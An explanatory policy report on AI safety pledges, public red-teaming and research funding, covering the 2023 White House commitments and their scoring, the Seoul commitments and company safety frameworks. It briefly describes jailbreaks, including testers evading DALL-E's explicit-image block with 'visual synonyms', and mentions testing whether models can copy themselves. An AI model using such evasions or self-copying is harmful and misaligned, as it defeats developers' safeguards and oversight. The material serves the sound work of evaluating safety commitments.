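# Voluntary Commitments, Public Red-Teaming and Government Research Funding as Ways to Reduce AI Risk

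## What the three instruments are and how each is meant to reduce risk

Governments that want safer artificial intelligence (AI) without passing a law have mostly used three instruments. They ask developers for public promises, back events at which outsiders try to make AI models fail, and pay for research. On 4 May 2023 the White House announced measures involving all three. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds academic research, would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the national total to 25. Seven developers (Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI) had agreed to open their models to a public test at DEF CON 31, a large hacker convention that August. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies on the president's behalf, would publish draft rules that summer for the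 government's own use of AI.

The draft rules apply to federal agencies, not AI companies, but officials hoped that states and businesses would copy them. They expected the public test to give researchers and the public information about how the models behave, and to reveal faults for the companies to fix. The institutes would pursue advances in fields such as climate, agriculture, public health and cybersecurity, and train people to work on AI. On a White House call with reporters the evening before, a senior official said that red-teaming had worked well in cybersecurity and that the aim was to adapt it to language models. The official also repeated the president's call for Congress to act. When a reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the record of social media, the official replied that everyone would need to behave responsibly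 with the technology, and that the White House wanted to discuss how the companies would fulfil their pledges.

Eight days later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), in which three of its researchers annotated the announcement almost line by line. Josh Wallin compared the $140 million with federal AI spending of more than $3.2 billion in fiscal year 2022. Wallin wrote that the institutes might be "a drop in the bucket" but could help coordinate the research community. Tim Fist welcomed the testing but thought it should ideally happen before a model's release, because preventing harm gets much harder afterwards. The DEF CON participants were to judge the models against two non-binding federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. Bill Drexel noted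 that critics had faulted both for being unenforceable. Drexel thought the test would give neither document more authority but might produce lessons for firmer rules later.

### Pledges

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to act in a stated way. The promise itself carries no legal penalty for breaking it. The seven developers' agreement to appear at DEF CON was a small example. The best-known set is the eight promises that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023, usually called the 2023 commitments.

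Most AI safety pledges concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models count depends on the pledge's wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered nothing already on the market when it was signed. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A developer well behind the leaders would have had few obligations under the July wording, but the September wording applied whenever it surpassed its own best model.

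A pledge lowers risk only if it names an action specific enough that someone could tell whether it happened, the company takes that action, and it would not have done so anyway. The action must also make some harm less likely. The 2023 text often fails the first condition. For instance, companies undertook to empower their "trust and safety teams", but the text gave no test for whether a team was empowered. A promise to give a named outside body two weeks' access before every release would be much easier to check.

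Wang and colleagues note that companies asked to make a voluntary commitment can decline, join but do nothing, do only part of what they promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Often nobody is responsible for monitoring them. Some companies fail in good faith, because it is hard for one firm to keep a promise that depends on its suppliers and competitors acting too. But a pledge can also make the public think a company is acting when it has changed nothing, which is arguably worse than no pledge. Because these pledges carry no penalty, much of the pressure to keep them comes from concern for reputation, which works only if outsiders can see what the company did. Wang and colleagues therefore want future pledges to require public evidence.

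### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The practice began with armies. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s or earlier. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had teams probe classified systems for weaknesses.

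In cybersecurity, the term "red team" still has a fairly strict meaning. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The group's purpose is to improve the organisation's defences by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

AI developers use "red-teaming" more loosely. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. In practice, testers usually type prompts into a model and examine the outputs. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed practitioners and found that those with a security background often object to calling this red-teaming,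 because it leaves out the organisation around the model and the setting in which people use it.

Who does the testing matters as much as the method. In internal red-teaming, the developer's own staff test the model. They can start early and handle material the company will not show outsiders, but they are judging their employer's product. Developers also contract outside experts, such as biologists, lawyers or security specialists. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, argue that they add knowledge the company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. The developer still generally makes the initial choice of what these experts examine, and decides which version of the model they see.

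Public red-teaming is open to people outside the developer and its contractors, usually as a contest or an event. Singh and colleagues trace it partly to the hackers of the 1980s and 1990s, whom companies first feared and later hired, and partly to bug bounties, which are payments for reporting software faults and were standard at firms like Google and Facebook by the early 2010s. In its guidance on generative AI, NIST says that members of the public bring their own experience of how people use a system and that such exercises can work better with large groups. It also says the quality of the results is related to the testers' background and expertise, which is a reason not to expect a crowd at a convention to find, for example, a subtle weakness in how a model handles virology.

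Timing also limits public red-teaming. Singh and colleagues object that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built, with no say over those still in development. Ahmad and colleagues point out, from the developer's side, that testing a released product shows its safeguards as users meet them, but the findings arrive after users have had access.

A test lowers risk only if it finds faults that could hurt somebody in ordinary or malicious use and the developer then fixes them. Ahmad and colleagues report a case where both happened. Outside testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that they could get round the block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the block before it deployed the system. Majumdar and colleagues write that someone has to log each problem,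 rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not broken something else. Without that process, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Five years before DEF CON 31, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already recommended red-teaming for AI and listed among its open questions whether any mechanism existed to get the lessons adopted.

Public events may also help even when the developer fixes nothing. Singh and colleagues credit them with teaching people how these models fail, which might make users more careful.

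### Research grants

The third instrument is public funding for research. It depends on more steps than the other two. Before funding can reduce harm, the grant has to pay for safety work, the work has to produce new knowledge, and developers have to learn of that knowledge and build it into their models.

Fist wrote in the CNAS notes that research on making AI systems safe was far behind research on making them more capable, and that government funding could possibly help. Nobody could yet look inside a model and explain a given output, so nobody could give firm assurances about its behaviour.

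The May 2023 grants only loosely fit that problem. Of the six fields the White House named for the new institutes, only cybersecurity is close to safety in Fist's sense; the others are mainly areas for applying AI. The grants are also small compared with what developers spend. Divided evenly, $140 million comes to $20 million an institute, while Fist put the cost of building a single leading AI system in early 2023 at around $100 million. This gap suggests that academics would be studying systems built by companies, on whatever terms the companies allowed. The grants can still be useful, since plenty of safety research doesn't require a new frontier model.

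The last step was even vaguer. Nobody on the press call explained how the institutes' findings would reach the companies. When a reporter asked how the findings would feed into the work of federal agencies, the official answered that AI has many applications and then turned to a different project, a shared pool of data and computing power for researchers.

### Three yardsticks and the counterfactual effect

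Anyone judging these instruments can ask whether the people responsible did what they announced, whether developers changed their behaviour as a result, and whether harm fell. The first question is easy to answer, because it only requires checking whether a company published the document it promised, the contest took place, or the foundation paid the grant. There is much less evidence on the second question, and less still on the third. For example, a contest can take place as announced and draw thousands of people without leading any developer to alter a model.

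Changed behaviour is harder to measure, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the instrument. The difference is the counterfactual effect. Suppose ten companies promise to let an outside body test each new model before release, and eight do it. Compliance is 80 per cent. But if seven of those eight would have brought in outside testers anyway, because their customers wanted it, the counterfactual effect is 8 − 7 = 1 company. If only three of the ten keep a stricter promise, but none would have done what it requires otherwise, compliance is 30 per cent and the counterfactual effect is three companies.

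(Counting companies is itself crude. The one firm that changed course might be the market leader, or it might have no dangerous model to test. And some of the seven might have dropped outside testing two years later, when a rival rushed out a release, had they not promised in public to keep it up. In that case the pledge did more than the first year's count shows.)

The 2023 commitments raised this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that the package formalised and expanded some measures that major AI firms were already taking. Researchers can compare signatories with their own earlier conduct or with similar companies that never signed. Both comparisons are imperfect, because industry practice was changing fast anyway and the firms that sign are probably those most inclined to act. Wang and colleagues propose asking the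 companies themselves, for instance in a report six months after signing that says what they did under each promise and which of those things they would not otherwise have done. Companies have an obvious motive to overstate their efforts in such a report, but outsiders can at least try to check specific claims.

Public red-teaming and government research funding should likewise be credited only with the risk reduction that would not have happened without them. A developer's own staff might have found the fault that a contestant reported, and a funded researcher might have done the same work with money from another source.

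Researchers mostly cannot measure harm directly. NIST acknowledges in its guidance that gaps in measurement make it difficult to estimate the wider or longer-term effects of generative AI precisely. The disasters that governments fear most are rare or have not yet occurred, so statistics would not show a fall in their number. Researchers usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether an attack that used to work on a model still does.

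### Why governments choose them, and the main worry

Speed is the reason officials give most often for seeking voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the lesson of social media was that "we've got to move fast", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). A pledge needs willing companies but no vote in Congress, and the talks behind the July pledges took about two months. Flexibility is another attraction. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, think about more than their legal exposure, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

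The Biden administration presented its pledges as a stopgap. In KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, White House aide Bruce Reed called them a "bridge to regulation" that had to be sturdy. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this "valuable first step" had to lead to binding rules. Three years later, the Trump administration also chose voluntary pledges, but spoke less of them as a step toward regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that the United States would stick to self-regulation after six companies signed a new accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called this approach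 in many ways a positive step. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that it leaves the companies free to define their own oversight.

Wheeler's objection is part of an older worry that voluntary measures take the place of binding ones. Experiments on environmental policy have tested this. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A later replication found no effect in its full sample, according to *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023; ESG stands for environmental, social and governance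 policies). Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100.

So the fear looks overstated for ordinary voters. But the replication's conclusion is about the lay public, and officials and legislators write the rules. The condition that Malhotra and colleagues found, near-complete membership, is also unusually easy to meet in frontier AI, where a handful of signatories can include most of the leading American developers.

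## The 2023 White House commitments and how sixteen companies scored on them

The 2023 commitments fit on three pages. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the signatories promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
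3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report faults;
5. give users a way to tell whether sound or pictures come from an AI, for instance by watermarking them;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
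8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

WilmerHale reported that President Biden announced the first seven signatories on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined. Apple signed last, in July 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

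Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the best on the market (in the July text) or the signatory's own best (in the September text). The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the promises outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

Some of the commitments are fairly easy to check. For example, companies committed to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who disclose weaknesses, or to adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties. Anyone can look for such a programme on a company's website, although the text sets no minimum for what it must cover or pay.

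Other wording is too vague to check. Under the commitment on researching risks to society, companies "commit generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Wang and colleagues point out that a company might protect children by stopping its model from producing sexual images of them, or by monitoring how young children use a chatbot. A company can't tell from the text which of these very different jobs it has taken on, or how much of it would be enough.

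### How the promises became scores

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of these promises in October 2025, in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. They drew seven indicators from the promise on public reporting and two from the one on outside fault-finding. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores. A company got 1 if its public documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they were insufficient or didn't exist.

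Only material that the company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024 counted as evidence. That included blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies, but not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. The researchers collected the main documents by hand, then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the results. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

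Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion, writing more specific criteria as they went. The team calls this substantial agreement, which seems generous because about half of the final scores were 1s, and two people guessing 1 half the time would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on how vague the promises were.

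One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Under the criterion Wang and colleagues set out in a longer version of the paper, a company must restrict access to the weights themselves, and restrictions on data or code don't count. OpenAI got 1 because it had described an internal service called AccessManager that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection got 0 because it had written that it restricted access to data and code but had not mentioned weights.

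The other two indicators for weight security cover cybersecurity around the weights and a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI passed the first and failed the second, so it scored 2/3, or 67%, on the whole promise. Inflection failed both and scored 0%. Each indicator is worth 1/30 of the overall score, or 3.3 percentage points.

### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The published AIES paper reports a mean score of 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results.

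The score sheet in the longer version gives these averages for each promise:

| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Outside fault-finding | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
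| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The paper's best-known finding is the poor result on weight security. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while the table has 23% and ten zeros. The figures differ because the researchers gave Palantir full marks by default on the score sheet, since to their knowledge it does not develop frontier models, but the abstract counts it as a zero. No company that the researchers actually assessed got full marks, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme. Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look. Stability AI, for example, releases its models' weights to the public, so it only needs to keep them secret until then.

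The companies averaged 34.4% on outside fault-finding, and half scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising because a company that pays for bug reports has good reason to publicize it. They connected the low scores with earlier research by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found company policies on such testing unclear and warned that researchers may hold back for fear of legal action.

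The scoring for bounties is stricter than the commitment itself. The White House text let companies either start a new bounty programme or extend an old one, but the researchers scored each option as a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one of the two and got half marks. Inflection could not have earned the other half, because it had no earlier programme to extend. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment in full, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

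The 92% for watermarking, by contrast, is too high. Half the companies had no flagship model that made sound or pictures, and the researchers gave those companies full marks. This inflates some overall scores. Inflection's 36.7%, for example, is 11 points out of 30, and four of those points are for watermarks it had no need to make. On the 26 indicators that applied to it, Inflection scored 7 points, or 27%.

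The scoring was also stricter on some indicators than on others. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two nonprofits that fight child abuse, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had put $2 million into a fund for AI education, but the researchers did not count this because the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities, not its nature, limitations and impact.

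The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. These two comparisons largely overlap, because the forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Membership itself also raised scores, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. This could explain up to 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

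Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better, which seems likely. Apple's last place is harder to interpret because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

### A score for disclosure

Companies could keep some of the promises without telling the public. For example, a company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero on weight security, the same as a company that had done nothing.

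This seems to have happened at least once. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories by email what they had done about the White House commitments, and later published the answers. Inflection replied on 16 January 2025 that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks. The reply would probably have earned Inflection the point it lost in the example above, but it came 16 days after the cut-off.

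The same email also shows why a zero might be deserved. Inflection wrote that it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, 18 months after promising external red-teaming. It had no formal watermarking system either. Even so, Inflection may not have broken its commitments. The July promise on red-teaming covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, so if Inflection never built one, it didn't have to run any tests. Wang and colleagues scored every company's flagship model whether or not it was that powerful, partly because, they say, the July text names several flagship models. But the text names them only as the models a new one must surpass to be covered.

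Other companies' answers also cast some doubt on the scores. The researchers had given Amazon a zero for external red-teaming, noting that they had found no relevant evidence. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on methods for testing its Nova models, using their expertise in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. The researchers may also have missed public evidence, because another entry on their score sheet mentions external red-teaming in Amazon's technical report on Nova.

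In a reply that the Center published with Schrantz's, Palantir objected that most of the commitments were meant for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and that developing these was not its business. It added that its bug bounty, which had scored zero because the programme didn't mention AI, covered all its software. Google answered under all eight headings, but some of its evidence was thin. To show that it shared information about risks, it cited another pledge, its signing of the Seoul commitments.

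Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises in private, but they consider it fair to judge them on what they publish, because these were high-profile public promises by companies that say they favour transparency. They also think it fairer to use only the companies' own disclosures, because each company then controls its score. They grant that publishing every detail of weight security would be a security risk, but at least one company had disclosed something under each of the three indicators, so others probably could too.

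The last argument is a persuasive case for more disclosure, since a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it. But the scores are still best read as the share of the promises for which a company had published a plausible account of what it did, not as a measure of compliance. Actual compliance could even be lower than a score suggests, because the researchers took companies' documents at their word and a false or exaggerated claim could earn a point.

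### No measurement from before the pledge

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, at the end of 2024, and have no earlier scores for comparison. Even perfect compliance would therefore not show whether the pledge had changed anything.

Companies earned some of their points for things they did before they signed. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the public contest at DEF CON in August 2023, a month before signing. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. Meta earned two points under the commitment on society's greatest challenges, for a climate partnership and a free machine learning course, and the evidence for both dates from 2022. A company can legitimately promise to continue something it already does, but these points don't show whether the pledge changed what the company did.

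Scoring a few developers that had not signed would have given at least a rough comparison. One candidate was Elon Musk's xAI, which had never been publicly named as a signatory, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. If xAI had also published model reports and run a bug bounty, there would be less reason to credit the pledge for signatories doing the same.

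People who follow the industry doubted that the pledge had a large effect. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that the promises were broad and not "game-changing". FedScoop noted that the companies were probably going to work on many of these issues anyway. It saw some evidence that the pledge had made companies more open, since Google and Salesforce had published progress updates. This openness is a small but real change, and it is easier to attribute to the pledge than the safety work is.

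When Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, the administration that had asked for the commitments was about to leave office, and FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with governments or building AI responsibly. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in the areas the commitments covered, even if the commitments themselves disappeared. If so, the work may not have depended much on the commitments.

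### Checks by journalists and the Brennan Center

Journalists had tried to check the promises before Wang and colleagues did. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as patchy. It drew on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work and thought most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties, but these excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues, whose criteria don't require a bounty to cover jailbreaks, still gave Microsoft full marks for outside fault-finding.

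The two accounts conflict on OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said its bounty excluded problems with the models themselves, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for extending its bounty to "model issues", citing a page from 2023. One of them is mistaken, unless the programme changed or they mean different things by the phrase.

Transformer also drew on press reports, which Wang and colleagues had excluded. It cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, into a single week. One whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI scored 100% for red-teaming in Wang and colleagues' later study, which looked at a different model, o1. A yes-or-no indicator would probably have missed the rushed testing anyway, because OpenAI did test the model.

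Both checks found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which is one of the risks the White House text lists for examination. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review also asked the seven original signatories about their commitments in July 2024, and all but Inflection answered. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on public reporting and fault-finding by outsiders, which roughly matches the later scores. But FedScoop noted that Heikkilä also reported progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, where Wang and colleagues found the least. The companies may have told Heikkilä about measures they had not published.

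The Brennan Center originally planned to review both the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, and its emails asked about both. Technology companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, agreeing to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The published review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025), rates only the Munich accord. It is still useful here because the reviewers faced the same difficulty and handled it differently.

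The accord's 27 signatories had three chances to report on its eight promises: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website and the Center's own email. The reviewers rated each promise as met, partly met or not met, and accepted what the companies wrote without checking it. They marked a promise "not applicable" if it did not apply to a company, which avoids giving points for such promises, as Wang and colleagues did for watermarking.

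While 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66% of the promises. According to the Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports didn't address the promise.

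Google's ratings show how much a company's score depends on what it chooses to write. The reviewers rated its website update as only partly meeting the promise to educate the public, because the update described support for media literacy in general terms. They rated its letter to Senator Warner as fully meeting the same promise, because the letter listed specific actions, including €25 million for media literacy.

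### What the reviewers want from the next pledge

Besides regular public reports, Wang and colleagues recommend that each pledge set specific goals and state what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also recommend fitting pledges to the company's role, so that a firm that builds no models does not promise to protect model weights. The White House had already acted on some of this advice in September 2024, when it obtained promises to combat sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft, for example, took on different duties suited to the platforms they run.

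Standard reports matter because companies grade themselves generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers prefer Anthropic's approach, which is to keep a web page listing each of its commitments beside what it has done about it.

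A public report still can't establish whether a company's model weights are secure, because the company has good reason to keep the details private. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors. This could help because an auditor could inspect a company's safeguards in confidence and publish only whether it had kept its promise.

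## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the promises to pause

The 2023 commitments had companies test new models for dangers but left open what they should do if they found one. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a pledge that went further, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nine had also made the 2023 commitments. The newcomers included xAI and companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

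An archived copy of the full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning its rules for testing frontier models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous, by the next AI summit, due in France in February 2025. In it, the company would name thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

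Outsiders can check this pledge more easily than most of the 2023 promises, because they can see whether a framework exists on the agreed date. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, and although it should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, nobody has to approve them. The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so, like the July 2023 text, it leaves out developers that have fallen behind.

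Under a clause that became important later, approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as the signatories explain the changes publicly.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. In the UK government's announcement, he added that the promise would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

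### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the group's tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

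The last six are probably the signatories that had published no framework for severe risks. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was still a draft. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one.

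When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, checked in June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework. They were sixteen months late, and the pledge gave nobody the power to enforce the deadline.

Not all ten frameworks resulted from the pledge, either. Anthropic had published its own in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The pledge could therefore have prompted at most seven. It probably did prompt several of those, since they came out in the days around the summit.

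### How a safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks. They share a basic design, in which a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic calls such promises if-then commitments. The safeguards usually include better protection of the model's weights against theft and limits on what users can get the model to do.

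Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic starts with quick tests of biology knowledge to find out whether a model has reached that point. It reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of these tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers exam questions well might still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials are also slow, and more powerful models are available by the time one finishes.

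Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic activated the safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. The main one is a pair of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users, such as legitimate biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and has tightened security around the model's weights.

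Finally, someone has to decide whether all this is enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. At OpenAI, staff report the test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee can overrule the leaders.

Most of the judgement goes into the wording of the threshold. Two careful people could look at the same laboratory trial and disagree about whether the model "significantly" helped. A number would be easier to apply, but it does little good unless reaching it requires some action. xAI's framework, for example, sets numerical limits for some risks but does not tie them to particular safeguards. xAI also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test reveals.

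### How the promises to pause changed

A pause pledge covers the case where a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy "implicitly [require] us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outruns its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

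Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest at the next biological threshold, where a model could help a team of experts with moderate resources build a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak or steal it. That would probably require security at around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to send governments advice on detecting such threats. Under the old design, Anthropic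 would have had to pause if it could not meet the standard it had set for that level, whereas now it would describe the shortfall in a public report and could continue.

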